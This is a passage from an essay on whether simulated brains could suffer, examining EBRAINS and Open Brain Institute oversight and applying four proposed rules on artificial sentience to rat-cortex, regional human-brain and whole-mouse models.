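| No use for "illegal or unethical activities" | Possibly, but the policy does not define "unethical" |
| Extra terms for a specific service | Yes, if the provider of a simulation service wrote one |

The ban on unethical activities comes closest to a rule about sentient simulations, since it arguably already forbids running a model in severe pain for no good reason. But the policy makes users solely responsible for how they use the services, and a scientist simulating depression to find a treatment would be unlikely to call the work unethical, so the ban would matter only if someone else noticed the simulation and complained.

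If that happened, EBRAINS would have more power than the HBP's ethics bodies had. It may monitor accounts and end a user's access, with or without notice, for breaking the terms or for any other reason the Access Review Committee considers adequate. It can also ask users to show that they are complying. The committee could therefore stop a worrying simulation on EBRAINS's services the same day. But the policy has no criteria for deciding whether a simulation is worrying, and it does not require the Access Review Committee to consult the Ethics and Society Committee.

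These terms may not last much longer. In a draft intellectual property policy, EBRAINS (2026) refers to a new set of rules that includes an Ethics Policy, which would take precedence for personal data, data from animals and "other ethically sensitive material". A brain model that might be sentient could reasonably count as such material, but only if the Ethics Policy or the people applying it treat it that way. EBRAINS's *Terms and policies* web page, which lists the rules for users, does not include an ethics policy.

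### Consciousness in the research plans

EBRAINS's scientific plans treat consciousness as something to explain. Amunts and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper partly as a scientific framework for EBRAINS, and in it they hope that machines simulating consciousness might help with the hard problem. In a later passage on ethics, they aim to anticipate philosophical and societal challenges and act on them, and they mention dual use, misuse and commercialisation. All three concern what people might do with the research afterwards. Like the HBP researchers who thought their work too fundamental for ethics, they leave out harm that might occur while a model is running.

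EBRAINS is preparing a roadmap for 2026 to 2036. It asked the research community for proposals in November 2025 and accepted 139 of the 159 it received. EBRAINS reported that more than 160 people discussed them in Munich in May 2026, and a writing team is due to summarise the results by the end of the year. The organisers sorted the proposals into five themes. A discussion of sentient simulations would fit most naturally under the theme of how to ensure the infrastructure's "sustainability, accessibility, and societal responsibility". None of the five themes mentions consciousness, though individual proposals may.

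Another theme is how to build digital brain twins that capture disease "well enough to guide intervention". This ten-year research goal raises the fidelity dilemma again. Brain twins usually represent whole regions by a few averages, as The Virtual Brain does, but doctors will want more accurate ones. The HBP's philosophers had thought that, for the time being, simulation could produce only an idealised brain. A good twin would resemble a particular patient's brain, so researchers would also have to consider whether that patient's consent to a scan covers experiments on the copy.

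### The largest recent simulations

The biggest brain simulations of 2025 and 2026 ran outside EBRAINS. Feng and colleagues report that a mouse cortex model with 9 million detailed neurons used 145,728 computing nodes on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model covers 86 connected regions, according to *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, the Allen Institute's press release from November 2025. The release suggests using the model to study how Alzheimer's disease or seizures spread, and to understand "cognition and consciousness". The model's developers want to simulate a whole mouse brain next and eventually a human one.

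The release does not mention an ethics review of the simulation, but this is weak evidence that nobody held one, because press releases often leave out such details. Animal research law would not have required a review. The release describes the model as a safe place to test treatments. Such tests are safe for patients and mice, and very likely for the model itself, since it is a cortex without the rest of a brain or a body. The claim will need more support if the team simulates the whole mouse.

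Two models have now matched the number of neurons in a human brain. Feng and colleagues report that, before their own simulation, another group had run a "Digital Brain" with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. The model built by Feng and colleagues has about twice as many synapses. They hope that models like theirs will help scientists study brain disorders and test possible treatments. Both goals are reasons to make the models more realistic, which would weaken the best argument for ignoring the models' welfare, that they are still so crude.

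Europe's most powerful machine for brain simulation is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) describes a project to track the performance of NEST, a program for simulating large networks of simple neurons, as models and computers change. The project had access to JEDI, a smaller system built to prepare for JUPITER, through an early access programme. It did not aim to simulate a human-sized brain, so there was little for an ethics committee to review.

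According to the paper's acknowledgements, a committee granted the project time on another of Jülich's supercomputers. A review could fit at this stage, since large simulations need a lot of computer time and somebody has to approve it. Asking applicants a few questions about the model then would add little work, whereas a separate ethics procedure would probably come late or miss the largest runs.

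### The Open Brain Institute

The Open Brain Institute inherited Blue Brain's models and tools in 2025, along with its practice of leaving the ethics of simulation to others. While Blue Brain was a partner in the HBP, it could point to the HBP's philosophers. The institute has no such partner by default, and because it is a separate foundation, the EBRAINS committee and user terms do not apply to it.

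The Open Brain Institute offers its models online, where outside researchers can set up virtual laboratories and run simulations without building the software themselves. Most of these simulations should be harmless. Simulating a single neuron or a small piece of rat cortex raises very little concern, as was true of Blue Brain's own experiments. The more important question is what happens as the models grow, since Blue Brain's final product was a model of the whole mouse brain.

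Any rule about simulated consciousness would have to come from the Open Brain Institute itself, as there is no sign that Blue Brain left it one. Blue Brain's *FAQ* stated that a simulation of consciousness would not be consciousness. If the institute took the same view, it would see no need for a rule. But its users may disagree, and some of them will know more about consciousness than the people who built the models. The institute could give them a way to report concerns without changing its own position.

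### Many users and no one in charge

The HBP had one budget and one board of directors, so in principle its leaders could have listed every large simulation it planned. This is harder for an infrastructure like EBRAINS, because its users choose their own experiments and many have employers and funders with no connection to it. The European Open Science Cloud (EOSC, 2026) reports that EBRAINS has 16,000 registered users, 258 software tools and 11 national nodes.

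This divides the knowledge a reviewer would need among several parties. For example, a user could combine a mouse brain model from one laboratory with a virtual body from a second and a pain pathway from a third, then run the combination on a national supercomputer. Each laboratory could truthfully say that its own part feels nothing. Staff at the computing centre would see a large job but might not know what it contained. Only the user would know that the parts now formed a whole animal with simulated injuries, and the user would have the strongest interest in continuing.

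The number of runs also matters. A project might run a troubling experiment once and then discuss it, but on a shared platform, hundreds of users could repeat it with small changes, and students could run it as an exercise. Each run may look negligible if the model is unlikely to suffer, but the expected harm grows with every repetition, and nobody at EBRAINS is responsible for estimating the total.

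Companies will make outside oversight harder. EBRAINS has endorsed a European charter that promises industrial users simpler contracts and safe management of their intellectual property. These are sensible ways to get useful research out of a publicly funded service, but a company testing a drug on a simulated brain may not publish its failed runs. Outside philosophers would then have little chance of noticing a problem, whereas Daniel Lim could spot one in the HBP's plans because they were public.

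EBRAINS monitors how heavily people use its services, so that one user's work does not slow down everyone else's. A very large run would therefore attract attention for technical reasons. EBRAINS could then ask what the user is simulating, without reviewing the thousands of small jobs. This would miss a small model that could suffer, but it would catch the whole-brain models that most people would worry about first.

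A refusal by EBRAINS would not necessarily prevent the experiment. The draft policy on intellectual property recommends open licences for software. As with the Neurorobotics Platform, a user EBRAINS turned away could therefore download the same tools and apply for time on another supercomputer, where the staff might never hear about the refusal.

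## How proposed rules for emulations would have applied to these projects

Neither the HBP's rules nor the EBRAINS terms of use require anyone to consider what a simulation might feel. Four proposals published between 2014 and 2025 would have required this. They range from a principle that a single researcher could follow to a worldwide ban. The earliest appeared in the HBP's first year and the latest just after Blue Brain closed. The assessments here therefore assume that each proposal was in force while the projects were running, and they are judgements about how a reasonable official would have read the wording.

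### The four proposals

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, wrote that emulated animals have uncertain moral status and suggested a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat them. He told Gizmodo that it might be best to assume that any emulated system "could have the same mental processes" as the original. He thought people should allow for the possibility that an emulated mouse feels pain, without claiming that it does. Under this rule, a virtual mouse would get the same protection as a living one.

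That protection depends on the country. In the United States, for example, the main federal animal welfare law excludes rats and mice bred for research, so treating a simulated rat the same as a laboratory rat would give it no protection under that law. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024) raises this problem about a similar proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went much further. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global ban until 2050 on research that tries to create "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in engineered systems, or that "indirectly and knowingly risks" creating it. He argued that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness and suffering. He also called for funding for research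 on artificial suffering, the results of which could end the ban early, narrow it or extend it beyond 2050.

According to Metzinger, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, and be able to represent something as bad for it. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it can't distance itself from the bad state. But his proposed ban covers all artificial consciousness, including kinds that, by his own account, would involve no suffering.

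Birch's framework is more gradual. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that "it would be irresponsible to ignore" and is detailed enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research might plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that could matter if it became one. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) recommends asking which of these categories, if either, a system fits, instead of whether it is sentient.

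Under Birch's framework, it is reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. He wants informed public bodies, such as citizens' assemblies, to judge what is proportionate. He also suggests licensing companies whose work carries even a small risk of creating an artificial candidate, on the condition that they sign up to a code of good practice. He tentatively suggests that the code should require a written justification, review by an independent panel, and openness about how many candidates the work creates. Researchers would also have to immediately publish any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals. Blue Brain and most of the HBP's partners were not companies, so the scheme would have had to include universities to cover them.

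Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, set out five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily or for funders to impose. Lappas is affiliated with Conscium, a company that also funded Butlin's work on the paper. The principles are:

1. **Objectives.** Give priority to research that helps prevent the suffering of conscious AI and explains the risks and benefits of consciousness in AI.
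2. **Development.** Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those objectives and effective safeguards minimise suffering.
3. **Phased approach.** Move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and consult outside experts on whether to continue.
4. **Knowledge sharing.** Publish results, but withhold information that would let irresponsible people create conscious systems and mistreat them.
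5. **Communication.** Avoid overconfident or misleading statements about understanding or creating conscious AI.

An organisation that comes to believe it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not release the system. Butlin and Lappas wrote their principles for AI research, but they cover academic laboratories and fit brain simulation with little adjustment.

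| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Someone emulates an animal | Treat the emulation like the animal | Nobody, unless a funder or government adopts the principle |
| Metzinger | Research aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | Stop until 2050 and study artificial suffering | Governments, after a global agreement that does not exist |
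| Birch | Work creates even a small risk of a sentience candidate | Get a licence and take proportionate precautions | A licensing body, guided by public panels |
| Butlin and Lappas | An organisation studies AI consciousness or might create it by accident | Assess systems, seek outside advice, pause if one seems conscious | The organisation itself, its funders and outside auditors |

### A piece of rat cortex

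Blue Brain's 2015 model of 31,000 neurons is the easiest case. Birch points out that neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the samples might be sentient. Blue Brain based its model on data from such slices. The model would deserve more concern than the slices only if it had something relevant that they lacked, but it had no brainstem, body or senses of its own. So it was probably neither a sentience candidate nor an investigation priority.

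The model's small size alone would not have ruled it out as a sentience candidate. Birch counts adult insects as candidates, and a bee has only about a million neurons. Blue Brain's later model of rat cortex had about four times as many, but a bee's neurons form a complete brain that controls a living body.

Sandberg's principle leads to the same verdict if the "original" is the block of tissue. If it is the whole rat, every experiment on the model would need the same justification as an experiment on a rat. The first reading makes more sense, because a rat's capacity for pain depends on much more than a third of a cubic millimetre of its cortex.

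Metzinger's ban is harder to apply because it depends on what researchers intend and know. In 2010 Markram did not think the simulated column was conscious, but he hoped the project would show where consciousness begins. A strict official would probably have allowed the column but refused the larger models Markram planned.

The word "knowingly" would also have rewarded the wrong behaviour. A leader who admitted that a good model might be conscious would have brought the project under the ban, while one who sincerely dismissed the idea might have escaped it. The HBP's philosophers would have put its modellers in a worse legal position by explaining the risk to them. Birch also questions the word, comparing researchers who sincerely dismiss the risk to a drunk driver who is reckless even though he believes he is driving safely.

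*Fifteen Recommendations*, an earlier version of Metzinger's proposal, does not include the word. It recommends that the EU ban all research within its borders that risks or directly aims at synthetic phenomenology. Such a ban would have closed the loophole, but officials would have had no accepted theory of consciousness to help them decide which projects carried the risk.

Butlin and Lappas's principle on communication would have affected Blue Brain before any of the others. They warn organisations not to seek attention or investment by promising to build a conscious system, and Markram's remarks about generating a conscious mind came close to such a promise. They also warn against overconfident denials, so Blue Brain would have had to rewrite the denial in its *FAQ*.

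Complying with any of the proposals, except a very strict reading of Metzinger's ban, would probably have taken a few days' work for this model. Someone would have had to write down why the model was not a serious candidate for sentience, and edit a web page.

### A human brain at the level of regions

The 68-region model that Goldman and colleagues built in The Virtual Brain represents the whole human cortex with a few hundred numbers. Because it sounds much more worrying than it is, it is a good test of whether a rule avoids false alarms.

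If this model's name were the only test, Sandberg's principle would give it the standing of a person. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg thinks that a suffering human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. He said that researchers would have a duty to look after brain-damaged emulations and might not be allowed to switch them off. Goldman and colleagues used 40 runs at each setting. If each run had counted as a human subject, they would have needed someone's consent to start it and perhaps a justification for ending it.

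That would be absurd for such a simple model. Distinguishing simulation from emulation avoids the problem. The regional model reproduces average activity but not the neurons and synapses that cause it in a brain, so it isn't an emulation as Sandberg's own roadmap uses the term. The principle therefore needs a minimum standard of accuracy before it applies.

Birch's proposed "brainstem rule" for lab-grown brain tissue could also produce a false alarm if read carelessly. Under the rule, tissue becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Goldman and colleagues' model did not regulate its own arousal in this way. It has sleep-like and wake-like states, but the researchers chose between them by changing one setting, and the model had no bodily needs to monitor.

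Metzinger's ban would not have covered the model either, since its makers did not try to create consciousness and do not seem to have thought that they might. But the ban could have affected the HBP's research plans. Amunts and colleagues' research plan included machines that would simulate consciousness. An official would have had to ask whether these machines would have experiences or only reproduce the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. The ban would cover an attempt to build machines with experiences, and Butlin and Lappas would allow such an attempt only under strict conditions.

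Under Butlin and Lappas's phased approach, a project should start with models like this one. Complying would again have taken little effort, unless an overcautious regulator had required a licence for every run. Researchers can run the model on an ordinary workstation, so this requirement would have created a great deal of paperwork without protecting anyone.

### A mouse brain at the level of cells

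Birch discusses a case very close to the one Blue Brain was working towards. He starts from OpenWorm, which began in 2011 and aims to emulate all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2014 the project put an early version in a Lego robot, with sonar in place of the worm's sense of touch and electric motors in place of its muscles. Stimulating the robot's nose made it stop, and triggering its touch sensors made it move forwards or backwards, depending on the sensor, although nobody had programmed these responses.

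Birch considers the living worm only an investigation priority, so even a perfect copy of its nervous system would not be a sentience candidate. He then imagines OpenMouse, a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of a mouse. If the emulation moved through a virtual or real environment and behaved in the ways that make a living mouse a sentience candidate, he thinks we would have to treat it as one too.

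Blue Brain did not get that far, because its final mouse model used average data and simplified some regions. OpenWorm's experience also suggests that such a model would not behave much like a mouse. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram since the 1980s, but it does not show how strong each connection is or how experience changes that strength. Part of the worm's steering towards a smell even takes place inside a single neuron.

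Blue Brain's mouse model was probably an investigation priority by Birch's definition, because further research could plausibly have made it a sentience candidate and the project intended people to experiment on it. A more accurate version with a virtual body would have become a candidate once it responded to injury as a mouse does.

Sandberg's principle would have applied earlier, because it does not require the model to behave like a mouse. Researchers would have needed the same kind of approval as for an animal experiment. Under the EU's 2010 directive, authorities normally have 40 working days to decide on a complete application, and can take another 15 if it is complicated. An approval can last up to five years, so the process would probably have delayed a simulation programme by two or three months at the start, rather than before every run.

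With narrow exceptions, the directive bars procedures likely to cause severe, lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, so some experiments might not have gone ahead. Markram's plan to reproduce psychiatric illness in a virtual brain could have fallen under this ban. But a modeller, unlike an animal researcher, could stop a run as soon as it had produced the necessary data, or disconnect the pain pathways if the study did not need them. Refusals would therefore probably have been rarer than for experiments on living mice.

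Birch's scheme would have added a public judgement on this type of research as a whole. The HBP consulted citizens about medical data, so it could have organised a similar panel on virtual mice. The panel might have taken most of a year, but it would have been needed only once. After that, the main burden would have been publishing any signs of sentience and the number of models that showed them.

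Butlin and Lappas's principles are voluntary but strict about systems that researchers expect to be conscious. In the current phase of AI development, the prospect of medical benefit alone does not justify building one. The work must also contribute significantly to protecting conscious AI or understanding its risks and benefits. Under these principles, if Blue Brain had believed that its virtual mouse was likely to be conscious, it could not have built the model just to study Alzheimer's disease. The project would also have needed a serious study of what the model felt, which the HBP's philosophers might have welcomed.

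The principle on knowledge sharing would have caused the most trouble for the HBP and EBRAINS, which wanted scientists to share and reuse models. Butlin and Lappas think a team that believes its system is conscious should generally not publish the full technical details, because others might copy the system and mistreat it. If a virtual mouse had seemed conscious, only vetted researchers could have had access to it.

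Metzinger's ban would have set these projects back the most. Birch tries to define what such a moratorium should cover and includes any neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal that is a sentience candidate. If the ban had begun in 2021, Blue Brain could not have finished its mouse model as planned and might have had to wait until 2050. It could still have published its data on mouse neurons and simulated separate brain regions. The loss to medicine by now would probably have been small, because the model was finished only recently, but it could have become large over the following decades.

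This table summarises the judgements:

| Proposal | Piece of rat cortex | Human cortex by region | Whole mouse brain by cell | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Not covered | Not covered, if the rule requires an emulation | Covered | Two or three months per programme, and some refused experiments |
| Metzinger | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if the leaders knew of the risk | The mouse model, possibly until 2050 |
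| Birch | Neither category | Neither category | Investigation priority, or candidate if it behaved like a mouse | Up to a year for a public panel, then licensing |
| Butlin and Lappas | More careful public statements | More careful public statements | Outside review, and a pause if it seemed conscious | Limits on sharing the model |

### What scientists did about brain organoids

Brain organoids, small pieces of living brain tissue grown from stem cells, raise much the same question as brain simulations. The evidence about them was also thin, but two scientific bodies published answers in 2021. A committee of the US National Academies concluded that organoids were extremely unlikely to have anything like consciousness or pain in the foreseeable future, and recommended revisiting the matter as organoids became more complex. The International Society for Stem Cell Research stated in its guidelines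 that there was no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids that would justify special review.

In their review *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024) similarly conclude that organoid consciousness is unlikely on current evidence but could become a concern as organoids grow more complex. They have an interest in the outcome because they want to use organoids for computing. They also support the Baltimore Declaration, which calls for safeguards against consciousness emerging in organoids.

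These judgements relied on what organoids lack, because there is no test for consciousness. Birch explains that an organoid is typically a cluster of cortical cells without a working brainstem, blood flow or sleep-wake cycles. Doctors declare a patient dead after permanent loss of brainstem function, even if much of the cortex remains. He argues that, for consistency, cortical tissue alone should not count as a sentience candidate.

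Some evidence was less reassuring. Birch describes an experiment in which Trujillo and colleagues kept cortical organoids alive for ten months and recorded their electrical activity. The bursts of activity grew stronger and more frequent, as they do in premature babies. The team trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain activity, and it could also estimate the age of older organoids better than chance. Birch calls the result a "wake-up call", although it did not show that an organoid was like a baby's brain, since the model measured only similarities.

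Scientists have also begun to give organoids something like a body. Alysson Muotri's team connected an organoid to a spider-shaped robot, as Hartung and colleagues describe. The organoid's activity controlled the robot's movements, and the team sent electrical pulses back to the organoid when the robot neared a wall. The HBP's Neurorobotics Platform created the same kind of loop for simulated neurons.

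The difference in oversight probably reflects institutions more than evidence. Organoids contain human cells, so researchers already had rules about donors' consent and a professional society that issued guidelines on stem cells. Brain modellers had no comparable body. A living human brain in a dish is also more disturbing to imagine than equations in a supercomputer, even if neither feels anything.

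The organoid findings put few limits on research, and the two bodies left others to decide exactly when an organoid would be complex enough to revisit them. But the bodies did state a conclusion that critics could challenge. The HBP could have done the same for its own models in a page or two, citing the missing brain regions, the lack of a body and the simplified neurons. This would have taken far less effort than following any of the four proposals.

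### Objections to binding rules

A rule that treats harmless models as possible victims would waste researchers' time and might persuade the public that conscious machines already exist. Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, now considers this kind of mistake the most immediate risk, and worries about "social hallucinations", in which many people wrongly believe that machines are conscious. Brain simulations could easily encourage this belief. For example, a headline about a "virtual human brain" at risk of suffering would badly misrepresent the regional model.

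*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the argument for Metzinger's ban rests on a category error. It describes his concern as an explosion of human-like suffering, but his argument does not require the suffering to be human-like, and he expects that machine suffering could be very different from ours. He also does not claim that conscious machines are inevitable. Anyone who holds that it is a mistake even to consider that a machine might suffer has to show why, and the long dispute between functionalists and defenders of the biological view suggests that this will be difficult.

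Rules for emulations could also lead to more animal deaths. If approval takes as long for a virtual mouse as for a living one, a busy laboratory may well choose the living mouse, which it already knows how to use. Birch thinks emulations might eventually replace animal experiments, and warns about the same problem with organoids. He argues that it would be inconsistent to favour experiments on clearly sentient animals over experiments on tissue that only might be sentient. He wants the same boards to review both, so that they can compare the harms.

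A simple calculation shows when the substitution would be worthwhile. Suppose that an experiment needs M mice, and that N runs of a simulation would answer the same question. Let p be the probability that the simulation can suffer, and assume that if it can, each run is as bad as the experiment is for one mouse. The simulation then causes less expected suffering if:

p × N < M

If the experiment needs 100 mice and p, the probability that the simulation suffers, is 1%, the simulation is better for up to 10,000 runs. Nobody knows the value of p, but under the formula a low value strongly favours simulation unless people run the model very many times. The formula also supports limiting the number of runs rather than banning the simulation, because a ban would give up the benefit to the mice as well.

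Research might also move to places without such rules. The ban proposed in *Fifteen Recommendations* covered only the EU, so it would not have applied to the teams in Tokyo, Seattle and Shenzhen that ran the largest recent simulations. Metzinger wanted a global agreement partly for this reason, but countries that expect medical or commercial benefits have little incentive to sign one. Butlin and Lappas admit that voluntary principles may fail where the incentives to ignore them are strong, and think laws will probably become necessary.

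The objection that laboratories would move abroad is weaker against modest rules than against a ban. A laboratory is unlikely to move to avoid a two-month review, especially if it would lose access to its grant and supercomputer. Animal research has continued in Europe under much heavier regulation. But under a ban until 2050, researchers who wanted to build a virtual mouse would have no legal way to do so at home.

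The hardest problem is that nobody can directly measure most of the triggers. An inspector can count a model's neurons but can't directly check whether it is conscious, whether its sentience is a realistic possibility, or whether its makers secretly suspect that it feels pain. The complexity index doesn't solve this, because even a very simple model can produce a score like that of an awake brain.

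Borrowing a threshold from human development does not help much either. The philosophers Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu suggested that organoids need no extra regulation until they resemble the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks. Birch objects that scientists don't know when a fetus becomes sentient, and that some researchers would allow for the possibility from 12 weeks. A fetal threshold for virtual brains would be just as uncertain, and someone would also have to decide which features of the simulation to compare with the fetal brain.

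Embodied emulations are easier to assess. Scientists could check a virtual mouse for the same signs of pain they look for in animals, such as tending a wound, avoiding the place where an injury happened, or giving up something valuable to escape harm. Birch thinks this evidence would be more trustworthy in an emulation than in a chatbot, which has learned from human writing what people find convincing. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a mouse has not learned this, so he would take its behaviour at face value.

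An isolated brain model has no behaviour to observe, so an inspector would have to judge it by its structure. The law already does something similar for animals. The directive protects all vertebrates as a group, so nobody tests each mouse for sentience before an experiment. A rule for simulations could likewise depend on which animal a model copies, whether it includes a working brainstem and how detailed it is. Such a rule would sometimes misclassify a model, but an inspector could tell whether it applied.
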